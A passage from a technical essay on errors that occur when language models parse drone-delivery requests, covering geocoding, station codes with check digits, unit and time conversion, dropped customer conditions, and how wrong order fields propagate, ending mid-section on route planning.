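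Many towns share a name. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) examines 51,249 place names and finds that 8,745 of them (17.1%) belong to more than one place. The proportion is much higher in the United States, where 1,779 of 3,200 names (55.6%) occur more than once. Street names probably repeat even more often, since most towns choose from the same small set of names. A delivery company that serves one city can search for addresses only in that city, but one that serves several neighbouring towns has to ask for the town or a postcode.

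Local names cause a different problem because the map may not contain them. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "PMU", which people at Purdue University use for the Purdue Memorial Union. OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain, lists the building as the Purdue Student Union. A language model can help because it may connect the two names, which a plain text search would not.

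The same ability to fill gaps leads models to invent identifiers. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) put 72 questions about simulated factories and warehouses to Qwen3-32B. To answer, the model had to pass a code for a station, supplier or other item to a database tool. When a user asked about the bonding station, it passed "BOND-1" instead of the real code, S4. With free-text fields, the model made up the code in 31 of the 72 cases (43%). When the schema listed the valid codes and their meanings, it made up none, and all 72 results were correct.

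The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model could not identify the bonding station as S4 until someone supplied that identifier. But a parser has the same problem if a developer connects it to a delivery network without a list of stations. The consequences could also be worse there. The factory query usually came back empty because no database contains BOND-1, whereas in a network with stations 1 to 36, almost any small number the model invents matches a real station.

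Giving the model a list of valid codes prevents it from inventing one, but it can still choose the wrong entry. Chethan's factories had only 6 to 14 stations each, so the perfect score doesn't show how well a model would choose among hundreds of stations, some with similar names.

### From an address to coordinates

A customer who gives a street address adds a geocoder to the chain. *ReaGeo* (2026) describes the usual method as splitting the text into geographic parts and looking them up in a structured database. For an address such as "9501 Roosevelt Blvd Ste 410 Philadelphia PA 19114", a typical geocoder works like this:

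1. It divides the text and labels the parts: house number 9501, street Roosevelt Blvd, suite 410, and so on.
2. It standardises them, for example by expanding "Blvd" to "Boulevard".
3. It searches its database for records that match some or all of the parts.
4. It ranks these candidates and picks the best one.
5. It returns the coordinates of that record. If the database lacks the exact building, the geocoder may estimate a point between two known house numbers or use the middle of the street. It usually adds a label that indicates how precise the match is.

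Language models can take over parts of this process. *Toward building next-generation Geocoding systems* (2025), a review of the field, lists their use as address parsers, classifiers of search results and agents that operate the geocoding tools. *ReaGeo* goes further by using a model to generate the location without the database.

A general-purpose model shouldn't write coordinates from memory. Choudhary and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna on questions about West Lafayette, Indiana, including finding coordinates, measuring routes and listing nearby shops. Without tools, it answered 3.1% correctly. In a smaller trial in four cities, its coordinates and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash were off by hundreds of metres to several kilometres. With map tools, GPT-6 Luna answered 99.3% correctly. This shows that the model can use the tools, but errors in the map wouldn't have lowered the score, because the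 answer key used the same map data. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) similarly found that all but one of the models it compared were more accurate when a separate program supplied the locations of the places in the text.

### Confident answers from geocoders

Geocoders also make many mistakes. In *MESSY STREETS*, Gaere and von Wangenheim (2026) collected addresses as they appear on websites, with abbreviations, repeated town names and stray characters, and confirmed that the streets exist. They ran twelve geocoders on 1,000 of these addresses. An answer counted as correct if it fell in the same map grid cell, about 1.2 by 0.6 km, as the true location. The last column of the table is the difference between the first two.

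| Geocoder | Gave an answer (%) | Right cell (%) | Gave an answer in the wrong cell (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 100.0 | 88.3 | 11.7 |
| Here | 99.1 | 85.1 | 14.0 |
| OpenCage | 98.4 | 68.2 | 30.2 |
| Pelias | 96.6 | 67.8 | 28.8 |
| Nominatim | 68.2 | 55.6 | 12.6 |

Google Maps found the right cell far more often than Nominatim, an open-source geocoder, because Nominatim returned nothing for about a third of the addresses. The two gave wrong answers at nearly the same rate. For a drone service, an empty result is fairly harmless because the software can prompt the customer for help, but catching a wrong answer requires some other check. Scoring by grid cell makes the results look a little worse than they are, since a correct point just across a cell boundary counts as wrong, but it also misses errors of several hundred metres within a cell.

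Gaere and von Wangenheim found that Nominatim returns no results unless every word in the address matches, so the "Ste 410" in the Philadelphia address is enough to make the search fail. They inspected twenty failed addresses by hand and could fix every one by editing the text. A parser that puts the suite number in a separate field and sends only the street address to the geocoder would therefore prevent many of these failures.

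Letting the model rewrite the address more freely risks ruining good addresses. For *AddrLLM* (2024), Yang, Wang and colleagues worked with JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company that had to re-route about 25,000 parcels a day because of bad addresses. They had several models rewrite a set of test addresses. JD's existing system already sent 90% of these parcels to the right station. An untuned model, Qwen-7B, ruined about 13% of the good addresses and repaired 8.4% of the bad ones, so the share of parcels sent to the right station fell to 79.1%. The model that Yang and colleagues trained for the task ruined only 0.1% and repaired 43.9%, which raised the share to 94.3%.

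Even a rate of 0.1% is too high if nearly all addresses are good. JD used the model in Zhejiang province, which handles about 2 million parcels a day, and called it for only 754 addresses a day that another program had flagged as abnormal. Yang and colleagues give computing cost as the reason. But rewriting every address would also have ruined about 2,000 good ones a day to repair a little over 300 bad ones. (Current models would probably do better than the 7-billion-parameter ones of 2024, though the same calculation applies to them.)

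The most worrying results on confident errors come from Puerto Rico. Padilla (2026), in *Wrong yet Confident*, started from the GPS positions of 24,501 places in Bayamón where a food aid programme had made deliveries. For each position, a geocoder produced an address and then turned that address back into coordinates. If $c$ is the original position, the test measures the distance

$$d\big(c,\ \text{forward}(\text{reverse}(c))\big)$$

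which should be close to zero. Google found a street address for 13,221 of the positions, and for 10.0% of those, the second set of coordinates was more than 2 km from the first. In 30 cases, the distance was over 10 km. All 30 carried the geocoder's strongest precision label and no error message. Across all of Google's results with its top label, "rooftop", only 50.6% passed the test.

Either of the test's two steps could be at fault, and a delivery service needs only the second, so the result doesn't show that a tenth of Google's coordinates in Bayamón are wrong. Padilla also chose Bayamón as a hard case, because it has both formal street addresses and rural ones based on kilometre markers. The other commercial geocoder exceeded 2 km in 0.5% of cases and a community-run one in 0.04%. Still, the result shows that a precision label is no evidence of a correct match. "Rooftop" means that the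 point is supposed to mark the exact building for the matched address, which may not be the address the customer meant.

Geocoding can easily hide a parser error. Suppose the customer wants 2093 Philadelphia Pike and the parser writes "Philadelphia Pkwy". A strict geocoder finds no such street in the town and returns nothing, which exposes the error. A tolerant one may match the name to Philadelphia Pike, and the package still arrives. But it may instead match a Philadelphia Parkway in another town and return the coordinates of a real building there, labeled as highly precise. In both of these cases, the planner receives only a latitude and a longitude, which don't show that the geocoder changed the street or the town.

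For street addresses, the geocoder may now be less reliable than the parser. If the parser gets 99.3% of addresses right and the geocoder finds the right cell for 88.3% of them, about 87.7% of orders end up in the right cell. A perfect parser would raise that by less than a percentage point. Customers' addresses should be cleaner than those on websites, which would help, but a drone needs a location much more precise than 1.2 km.

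### Flats, floors and windows

A drone that delivers to a particular window needs more than the building's coordinates, which are enough for one that lands in a yard. *LogisticsVLN* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated system for window delivery. A customer's message might mention the item, a floor, a green flower pot by the window and some irrelevant details. A language model extracts only the floor number and the object that marks the window.

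The drone has no plan of the building. It starts at the bottom and climbs in steps. At each stop, a second model that can interpret images counts the new floors in view. Once the count reaches or passes the target floor, the drone moves down by a proportionate distance. For example, if the last climb was 9 m and brought three new floors into view, and the count is now one too high, it descends 3 m. It then circles the building and looks for the flower pot.

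With the best of three image models, the system completed 54.7% of 300 tasks at 22 buildings. The drone stopped at the wrong height in 24.9% of tasks according to the results table, or 27.9% according to the text. When the image model reported finding the object, it was wrong 15.9% of the time. Models that did worse on this measure often relied too much on colour and picked a different object that matched the description. All these models are small and fairly old, so newer ones would probably do better.

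Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the language model extracted the wrong floor, and their measure of height wouldn't reliably show it. They count a height as wrong only if it is more than 7 m off. If each storey is 3 m high, the model could be off by two floors and the height would still count as correct. The object field gives some protection, because a drone that is one floor too low may still have the right flower pot in view, but it doesn't help if a neighbour on that floor has the same pot.

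Customers can also cause the error by giving a correct but ambiguous address. The third floor is two storeys above the ground floor in the United States but three above it in Britain, so a parser can copy the 3 correctly without determining which window the customer means. A missing flat number is easier to handle if the system knows the building contains flats and asks for the number.

### Why node numbers from 1 to 36 are risky

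A service with fixed stations can avoid geocoding, and its choice of station codes affects how many errors its software can detect. Numbering the stations 1 to 36 is about the worst choice for detecting errors.

If nodes are numbered 01 to 36, a range check misses most single-digit errors. Changing one digit of 14 can produce 18 other numbers, and 12 of them are valid nodes (04, 10 to 13, 15 to 19, 24 and 34), so the check catches only six. Across all 36 nodes, it misses 390 of 648 possible single-digit errors, or 60%. It would catch a swap of the digits in 14, because there is no node 41, but not in 12, because node 21 exists.

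The problem is that too many of the possible codes are in use. If the company instead gave its 36 stations random four-digit codes, only 36 of 10,000 possible codes would be in use, and a single-digit error would lead to another station about 0.35% of the time.

A check digit can remove even that risk. It is an extra digit at the end of a code that software calculates from the others. H. Michael Damm published a particularly simple method in 2004, which needs only this table:

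| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| **1** | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| **2** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| **3** | 1 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **4** | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| **5** | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| **6** | 5 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
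| **7** | 8 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| **8** | 9 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| **9** | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

The calculation starts in row 0. For each digit of the code, the number in that digit's column gives the next row. For node 14, row 0 and column 1 give 3, then row 3 and column 4 give 9, so the check digit is 9 and the full code is 149. Running all the digits of a correct code through the table in the same way gives 0. For 149, the last step is row 9 and column 9, which give 0. Any other result means that the code is wrong.

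If someone types 159, the results are 3, 8 and 5, so the software rejects it. It also rejects 194, which gives 3, 6 and 7.

The method catches every single-digit error because no number appears twice in any row or column. A wrong digit leads to a different number in the same row, which puts the correct and wrong codes in different rows for the next digit. Each column has a different number in every row, so the two results stay different to the end of the code. Damm also arranged the table so that swapping two neighbouring digits always changes the result. Jacobus Verhoeff's 1969 method catches the same two kinds of error with more complicated tables based on the symmetries of a pentagon. Either method misses about one in ten of the errors that garble the code more thoroughly, but the software can still check whether a station has the resulting code.

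A check digit can't show whether the customer or the parser chose the right place. With check digits added, node 7 becomes 076 and node 14 becomes 149. An order from 149 to 076 passes the check even if the customer wanted a delivery from 076 to 149. A code left over from last week's order also passes, as does a valid code for the wrong hospital.

The check digit also works only if the customer supplies it. If the customer writes "node 14" and the system adds the 9 after parsing, the digit can't catch any earlier error. The check digit can also conflict with the list of valid codes that worked well for Chethan. A schema that accepts only valid codes forces the model to output one, so a customer's mistyped 159 becomes the code of a real station before the check digit can expose the error. The developer can avoid this by having the parser copy the code exactly as the customer wrote it and having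 ordinary software check the digit.

### Codes, map pins and saved addresses

Customers can identify a place without describing it in words, and each way of doing so prevents different errors.

| Method | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code with a check digit | Nearly all typing and copying errors | A correct code for the wrong station, or two codes in the wrong fields |
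| Pin on a map | Parsing and geocoding errors, including streets with the same name | A pin on the neighbour's house, or no flat or floor |
| Saved address | Repeated parsing and geocoding of the same address | An out-of-date record, or the wrong choice between two records |

Codes suit a network of fixed stations, where the company can print them on signs and show them in its app. They would work poorly for private homes, since few people will look up a code for their own garden.

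A map pin goes into the order as coordinates, so neither the parser nor the geocoder can change it. As Padilla points out, a system that already has a validated GPS position doesn't need geocoding. But a new pin hasn't been validated. At low zoom, a finger covers several houses on a phone screen, and a phone that fills in its own location may be wrong by the width of a garden, or by several kilometres if the customer is ordering from work.

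Saved addresses work best with free-text requests. The customer can write "bring it home", and the parser only has to choose from a short list of that customer's saved places or "none of these". If a drone has delivered to an address before, the saved coordinates can come from that delivery, which is better evidence than any geocoder's label. The first delivery to a new address still needs a pin or a geocoder, and customers have to update their saved addresses when they move.

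## Wrong weights, wrong times and dropped conditions

Software can check a destination against a map or a list of stations, but it has no such reference for the weight of a box or the requested delivery time, where almost any value within the drone's limits could be right. Most errors in these fields are therefore plausible wrong values. A message can also contain a condition for which the order has no field. The order then omits the condition and contains no wrong value that a check could detect.

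### Pounds, kilograms and missing units

The order for the 3 kg box has a field called payload_kg. If a customer writes "7 lb", the parser or some other program has to multiply by 0.4536 before filling in the field. A parser that skips this step writes 7 instead of 3.2, and the service sends a bigger drone than it needs or turns the job down. Treating kilograms as pounds is worse, because the drone then carries more than twice the planned load. This happens if the field is just called "payload", the planner uses pounds, and the parser copies the 7 from a customer's "7 kg".

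Most recent models convert units well in simple arithmetic, but some do not. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five open-weight systems short arithmetic problems, then restated the quantities in a smaller unit, such as 200 cm for 2 m, while still asking for the answer in the original unit. Accuracy fell by at most 2.6 percentage points for four systems, but from 98.0% to 69.9% for Mistral Small 4, which gave 265 answers that were wrong by an exact power of ten. In a delivery order, such an error could turn 500 g into 5 kg or 0.05 kg. The rate for real orders could be very different, because the unit problems involved lengths and volumes rather than weights, and Mistral ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Fractions affected more of the systems. Writing 1/2 instead of 0.5 lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points for the three Qwen systems and by 9 points for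 Mistral.

Comparing two weights in different units is harder when they are close together. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that models seem to use the numbers and the units as separate cues instead of first converting both quantities to one scale. If a drone can lift 3 kg and a parcel weighs 7 lb, the parcel has the larger number but the smaller unit, so only converting 7 lb to 3.18 kg shows that it is too heavy.

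A model may also default to a particular unit. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) reports that accuracy generally drops outside a model's default system. On fiscal data, seven models averaged 62.5% for amounts in US dollars and 46.8% for pounds sterling. These figures are for currencies, not weights, but if a customer writes "it weighs 7", a model could plausibly use whichever unit was most common in its training text.

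Longer reasoning doesn't reliably expose a wrong unit conversion. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted wrong conversions into models' reasoning. Models often checked their work after an arithmetic error, but they often let a unit error pass without comment. GPT-4o mini used one of the wrong conversions and gave a final answer of 9,600 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was largely unaffected, so this may be a smaller problem with strong models.

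A developer can avoid most of these errors by having the parser only copy the number and the unit, exactly as the customer wrote them, into two separate fields. Ordinary code then converts pounds to kilograms. If the unit field is empty, the system prompts the customer for the unit.

### What the extra weight does to the flight

Dorling, Heinrichs and colleagues (2016), in *Vehicle Routing Problems for Drone Delivery*, give an idealised formula for the power a drone with several rotors needs to hover:

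$$P=(W+m)^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{g^3}{2\rho\varsigma n}}$$

Here $W$ is the mass of the frame, $m$ the mass of the battery and payload, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $\rho$ the density of the air, $\varsigma$ the area each rotor sweeps and $n$ the number of rotors. A drone stays up by pushing air down, and the thrust it needs is proportional to its mass. The speed of the air through the rotors grows with the square root of the thrust. Power is thrust times that speed, so it grows as mass to the power 3/2, which is the exponent in the formula.

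For the same drone in the same air, everything except the mass cancels out. Consider a drone that weighs 10 kg with its battery. The planner expects 7 lb of cargo, which is 3.175 kg, but the customer loads 7 kg:

$$\left(\frac{10+7}{10+3.175}\right)^{3/2}\approx1.290^{3/2}\approx1.47$$

If the drone can lift the load, it needs about 47% more power to hover than the planner assumed, so a battery expected to last 30 minutes lasts about 20.

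The penalty in forward flight is smaller. *Mass Scaling Laws for Energy-Optimal Horizontal Multirotor Flight* (Patnaik, Michel and colleagues, 2026) derives how extra payload affects a drone cruising at its most efficient speed, and confirms the result with flights of two drones. The most efficient speed grows with the square root of the mass, and the energy per metre grows in proportion to the mass. The overloaded drone therefore uses 29% more energy per metre if it flies about 14% faster than planned, and slightly more if it keeps to the planned speed.

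The drone usually flies home empty, which reduces the effect further. If both legs are the same length, the planned energy is proportional to 13.175 + 10 and the actual energy to 17 + 10, an increase of 16.5%. If the plan would have used 80% of the battery, the flight uses 93%, and the drone gets home with only 7% left. If the plan would have used 90%, the battery runs out with about an eighth of the return leg still to go. These figures leave out take-off, landing and wind, and the reserve also has to cover errors in the planner's energy model. Dorling and colleagues replace their curve with a straight line to make routes easier to calculate. On their small drone, the line is off by an average of 3.1% for up to 3 kg of battery and payload, but by 12.8% for up to 10 kg.

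### Air Canada Flight 143

The best-known unit error in aviation led to a Boeing 767 running out of fuel in flight on 23 July 1983, on its way from Montreal to Edmonton via Ottawa. The crew glided it to a former air base at Gimli, Manitoba, and all 69 people on board survived.

Lockwood (1985), in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*, reconstructed the calculation. The fuel gauges were blank, so mechanics measured the tanks by hand and found 7,682 litres. The flight plan required at least 22,300 kg. Mechanics and pilots then worked out together how much to add:

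1. They multiplied 7,682 by 1.77 and got 13,597. The figure of 1.77 was the weight of a litre of fuel in pounds, but they took the result for kilograms.
2. They subtracted 13,597 from 22,300, which left 8,703.
3. They divided 8,703 by 1.77 to get back to litres. The answer was about 4,900, and the man fuelling the aircraft suggested rounding it to 5,000.

They should have added about 20,000 litres. The aircraft left Montreal with less than half the fuel it needed.

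The captain checked the figures and correctly found that the arithmetic was right. In Ottawa, he asked for a new measurement of the tanks but repeated the same conversion. The result matched what the crew expected, so it raised no alarm. Running the same parser twice on the same message has the same weakness, because the second run can repeat the first run's error. Working gauges would have shown the shortage directly, without relying on the conversion, and Lockwood concluded that taking off without them was illegal.

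Flight 143 is not evidence about language models. People made the error, and they made it while converting between two correct measurements, not while reading a request. The mistake left the aircraft with too little energy on board, whereas a wrong payload makes the drone use more than planned, though both can end a flight early. The accident also took blank gauges, missing training and two faulty checks. In a badly designed delivery chain, one number without a unit could be enough, and there would be no pilot on board to glide the drone down. (A drone that monitors its own battery may at least turn back in time.)

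The 767s were the first metric aircraft in a fleet that used pounds. According to the inquiry's recommendations, reproduced in the FAA's *Recommendations PartV* (2024), using one standard unit across the whole airline mattered more than whether that unit was metric or imperial. For a delivery network, that means recording every weight in kilograms and including the unit in the field's name.

### Commas, boxes and batteries

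In much of Europe, people write one and a half kilos as "1,5 kg". Software that deletes commas as thousands separators turns this into 15. JavaScript's parseFloat function stops at the comma and reads "3,5" as 3. This error is more dangerous because the drone then carries more than planned. "1.500 kg" means one and a half kilos to a British reader and one and a half tonnes to a German one. A language model has an advantage because it can use the language of the request to interpret the number. The developer can keep that advantage by having the parser record both the original text and its interpretation, so that code can compare the two. If the drone can lift at most 10 kg, only the one-and-a-half-kilo reading is feasible.

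A request for "a couple of boxes" gives a rough count and no weight. If the schema requires a payload weight, the parser has to fill in a number, and the planner can't distinguish a guess from a measurement. Even a stated weight may be approximate. In Wassim and colleagues' first sample message, the box weighs "around 3 kilograms", but the record lists 3 kg. The difference hardly matters for a drone that can lift 10 kg, but it could overload one that can lift only 3 kg.

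The request "two boxes, 3 kg" could mean 3 kg or 6 kg in total. If the order has only a single payload field, the ambiguity is easy to miss because either number looks plausible. The order should instead record the number of items, the weight as written, and whether that weight is "each", "total" or "unclear". Code then calculates the total, and "unclear" triggers a question to the requester. Weighing the boxes at the pickup station would be more reliable than using any parser.

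A box of the right weight may still contain something that can't go by drone. The US rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, ban hazardous materials, including flammable liquids and many lithium batteries. A customer may not realise that perfume or a power bank could count. The LLM-DaaS record has no field for contents, so "3 kg of old laptop batteries" and "3 kg of books" would produce the same order. A keyword filter would catch "batteries" but miss "my cordless drill". A language model can recognise that a cordless drill may contain a battery, so it makes sense to have it flag suspicious contents, but the customer should also have to answer a direct question about what is in the box.

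### What "five" can mean

Times add another difficulty, because small words around the number determine which limit it sets. In this table, five means 5 pm.

| The customer writes | Pickup | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| "Deliver it at 5" | Any time that allows this | Close to 17:00 |
| "Deliver it by 5" | Any time that allows this | No later than 17:00 |
| "Deliver it after 5" | Any time that allows this | No earlier than 17:00 |
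| "Pick it up at 5" | Close to 17:00 | Any time after pickup |
| "It's ready at 4 and I need it by 5" | No earlier than 16:00 | No later than 17:00 |
| "Send a drone at 5" | Unclear | Unclear |

The order for the 3 kg box has one time field, latest_arrival, which suits only "by 5". A customer who writes "after 5" because nobody is home until then needs an earliest time instead. The parser may leave latest_arrival empty, which allows the drone to come at three, or it may enter 17:00, which makes the drone come before five, when the customer is out. The second error is more likely if the schema requires the field. Separate fields for the earliest and latest time at each stop would remove the problem, and "at 5" would become a short window whose width the company decides.

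A parser can also lose the sequence of stops. The request "Take the box to node 14, but get the key from node 3 first" names node 14 before node 3, although the vehicle must visit node 3 first. If the parser returns a plain list of places, a route planner that chooses the sequence itself, such as NELV's, may send the vehicle to node 14 first because that route is more efficient. The parsed request has to include the rule "3 before 14", and the planner has to obey it. There seem to be no published figures on how often parsers lose such a rule or confuse "by" with "after".

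### From "before 5 tomorrow" to a timestamp

A planner needs a timestamp with the date, the time and the offset from universal time. For example, a customer in London might write "I need it before 5 tomorrow" at 16:10 on Saturday 27 March 2027. British clocks go forward that night, so the offset changes before the deadline.

| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the time words and decide which stop they belong to | Parser | "before", "5", "tomorrow"; delivery |
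| Fetch the time of the message and the time zone of the destination | Code | 27 March 2027, 16:10, London |
| Move the calendar on by one day | Code | 28 March 2027 |
| Choose between morning and afternoon | Code, if opening hours rule one out; otherwise the customer | 17:00 |
| Look up London's offset for that date and time | Code, with a time zone database | +01:00 |
| Turn "before" into a limit | Code | Latest arrival 2027-03-28T17:00:00+01:00 |
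| Check that the time is in the future | Code | It is |

Only the first step needs a language model. Whether a drone can meet the deadline is a separate check.

The offset is easy to get wrong because London is still at +00:00 when the customer writes. Software that reuses this offset for Sunday produces 17:00+00:00, which is 18:00 in London that day. The drone could arrive almost an hour late and still be logged as on time. In October, reusing the offset would make the deadline an hour too early.

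"Tomorrow" can be ambiguous, since someone who writes it at 00:20 may well mean the day that has just begun. The rules in *PACE* (2026), a study of hidden conflicts in user requests, are a reasonable starting point. They first resolve expressions such as "this Friday" against a reference date, choose the most natural reading, and treat a booking as invalid if it falls in the past. The developer also has to assign hours to vague words. The code library in *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the afternoon as 12:00 to 18:00 and the evening as 18:00 to midnight. Under that definition, a drone could make an "evening" delivery at 23:50, which is later than most people would want.

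### How well models handle dates and times

The best model in the NELV test got 85% of time values right, but that test mixed easy and hard expressions. Other studies show more about where the errors come from.

One cause is that a model doesn't have the current date unless it is supplied. In a case in *TRACE* (2026) very similar to the one above, a user asked for a reminder at "tomorrow 5PM". The base model guessed today's date from a raw timestamp and set the reminder in the past. The last step in the table would catch this error, but not a wrong guess that put the reminder in the future.

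Models with a clock tool usually call it when a message gives no date. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested agents on conversations that a user resumes after a break. The main reasoning models were good at calendar arithmetic with explicit dates. They called the clock in 157 of 168 responses (93.5%) when the user's message gave no date, and in 30 of 168 (17.9%) when it included a timestamp. Another model, which was worse at classifying past dates, called the clock in one of 42 responses to undated messages. A delivery service has no reason to accept even a 6.5% rate of missed calls, since its software can attach the current time to every message. The timestamp matters most when a customer returns to an old conversation and writes "same again tomorrow".

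Clock changes and time zones are much harder than ordinary dates. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 500 realistic questions, written by GPT-5 Pro and checked by people. GPT-5-nano got 73.2% exactly right and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 57.8%, although about 96% of their answers had a valid format. The open models with usable results scored between 10.2% and 28.0%. All these models are small, and the questions concentrate on awkward cases, with 150 about clock changes and only 50 about relative days. The strongest current models would surely do better, but a delivery company may prefer a small one because it's cheap and fast.

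Three open models fine-tuned on about 60,000 generated questions scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on new questions from the same generator, but only between 36.6% and 45.2% on the realistic questions. LLM-DaaS also trains and tests its parsers on messages from one source, so their accuracy may well drop similarly with real customers.

Letting code calculate the date appears to help. Su and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 to find and interpret time expressions in news text. It got 49% right when it wrote short programs that a computer then ran, and 38% when it wrote the start and end times itself. The prompt for the code also explained the time concepts in detail, which may account for part of the difference. Both scores are low partly because a missed expression counted as wrong and because phrases such as "the third quarter" are harder to interpret than "by 5".

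*ASPERA* (2025) found that GPT-4o made errors when writing code that combined several date and time functions. The errors in that analysis stopped the program, so they were visible. Code that runs but returns the wrong Friday is worse because the error could go unnoticed. For a delivery service, it would be safer to have a developer write and test one function for each common kind of date or time expression, and have the parser choose only which function to call and with what values.

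Some dates are ambiguous unless the user gives more detail. For *Switchcraft* (2026), researchers had to edit 86 conversations in a benchmark (17% of it), all but one because of ambiguous times. Users had written requests like "fly on the 25th of December" without a year, but the answer key used 2023. A drone service can normally assume the next such date, but a test set that relies on unstated details like this would mark a sensible parser as wrong.

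### Requests the order has no field for

Some sample messages in LLM-DaaS include requests that its order format has no fields for. One customer wants to send 7 kg from node 18 to node 1 and also asks for the exact drop-off time and a picture of the delivered package. Another wants someone to check the drone's battery before it leaves. Wassim and colleagues pair both messages with the usual four fields, which omit the extra requests.

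A parser trained on such pairs learns to leave these requests out. An order without the photograph counts as correct under the training data, and later software treats it as complete because it meets the schema. The system can ask for a forgotten weight because the payload field is empty, but a dropped photograph request leaves no empty field. The parser can therefore score 100% on validity and field accuracy and still lose part of the request.

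The paper's judging model penalised such omissions only slightly. It gave 0.9673 to the Qwen-2.5 order that lacked the battery check. In test case 2 for Phi-3.5, its comment on the answer before fine-tuning listed alternate routes among the missing crucial details. After fine-tuning, Phi-3.5 returned the two nodes and the weight but no alternate routes, yet the judging model gave it 0.9977 without mentioning the omission.

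The loss is fairly harmless in these examples, because LLM-DaaS compares the batteries of its drones anyway and a customer can do without a photograph. Other requests set conditions on whether or how the drone should fly, such as "only if it isn't raining", "don't leave it if nobody answers", "keep it upright" or "cancel if you can't get here by 5". NELV loses the urgency of a medicine delivery for the same reason. A developer can add fields for the most common conditions, but customers will always think of others.

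A field for unhandled requests gives those a place to go. For the second customer above, the order might look like this:

```
{
  "order_id": 77,
  "pickup_node": 20,
  "destination_node": 14,
  "payload_kg": 3,
  "latest_arrival": null,
  "unhandled_requests": [
    "check the drone's battery before sending it out"
  ]
}
```

The parser adds any request that fits no other field to the list, in the customer's own words. An order can go on to the planner if the list is empty; otherwise it has to wait until a rule, an employee or the customer deals with each entry. A rule can automatically clear a request for a battery check, since the planner already does one. If the customer wrote "only if it isn't raining", the system may have to tell them that it can't guarantee this.

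The field for extra requests works only if the parser fills it in, and the schema can't ensure that because an empty list is valid. The developer therefore has to test it with messages that contain known extra requests and count how many end up in the list. Code can help by marking which words of the message the parser used for each field and showing what is left over. Words like "good afternoon" and "thanks" will often be left over, but a leftover "only if" probably means the parser dropped a condition.

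Conditions may be hard to extract even when there is a field for them, as in the air-traffic study. Copying a whole clause into a list should be easier than splitting it into a command, a value and a condition. But a parser could still shorten "only if it isn't raining" to "rain", so the order should include the full sentence it came from.

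## How a wrong field becomes a wrong delivery, and which errors matter most

A wrong value in an order does no harm until a vehicle acts on it. Before that, the order goes to a planner and then to whoever loads the drone, and either may have information that contradicts the value. How far an error gets depends more on whether they have that information than on the size of the error.

Suppose the service that flies the 3 kg box from node 7 to node 14 checks only each order's format and whether its values are in range, and staff load the drones by hand. The table shows how four errors would pass through this service. For the weight error, assume the box is heavier and the customer writes "30 kg", but the parser drops the zero.

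| Error in the order | Planner | Loading station | Vehicle | Recipient | Last chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination 15 instead of 14 | Normal order | Normal box, unless it has an address label | Normal flight | Node 15 gets a stranger's box, node 14 gets nothing | Before the drone releases the box |
| Pickup and destination swapped | Normal order | Node 14 has no box to load | Arrives empty | Nothing arrives | Loading at node 14 |
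| 3 kg instead of 30 kg | Chooses a small drone | The box is obviously too heavy | Can't take off | The box is late | The attempt to take off |
| 5 am instead of 5 pm | No plan if 5 am has passed, otherwise a normal order | Perhaps nobody on duty | Normal flight | The box may come in the night | Before the drone releases the box |

The wrong digit in the destination goes undetected longest. Staff at node 7 see nothing wrong, because the box is in the right place and has the right weight. The drone compares its position with the route to node 15 and finds no deviation. A customer following the flight on a map might notice the mistake and call, but the flight may last only a few minutes. Otherwise, the people at node 15 are the first to notice, when they receive a box they didn't order. At node 14, the missing box looks like an ordinary delay for a while.

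Swapping the two stations puts two wrong values in the order but usually does less damage. The drone flies to node 14, where nobody has a box for it, so the company wastes a flight and may miss the deadline. But if node 14 is busy, staff may load another customer's waiting box, and two deliveries go wrong.

When the parser understates a box's weight, a large error is safer than a moderate one because the drone can't take off. Suppose a drone weighs 10 kg with its battery and can produce about twice the thrust it needs for a planned take-off mass of 13 kg, so it can lift about 26 kg in total. With the 30 kg box it would weigh 40 kg and stay on the ground, even if a careless loader missed the error. But if the box weighs 13 kg and the parser drops the 1, recording 3 kg, the total is 23 kg and the drone takes off. By the hover formula of Dorling and colleagues, it then needs $(23/13)^{3/2}\approx2.35$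 times the planned power, so a battery that would last 30 minutes at the planned mass lasts under 13.

The effect of the wrong time depends on when the customer writes. At 10 am, a deadline of 5 am the same day has already passed, so the planner can't meet it. If the parser enters 5 am the next day, the seven-hour window becomes a nineteen-hour one. A planner that sends every drone as soon as possible would still deliver on time, and nobody would learn that the order was wrong. A planner that holds deliveries for quiet periods could leave the box on a doorstep at 3 am. With that planner, the error would cause trouble only on busy days, which would make it hard to trace.

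### Why the planner doesn't object

If $p$ is the pickup station and $d$ the destination in the order, the planner solves

$$\xi^*(p,d)=\arg\min_{\xi\in\Omega(p,d)}C(\xi)$$

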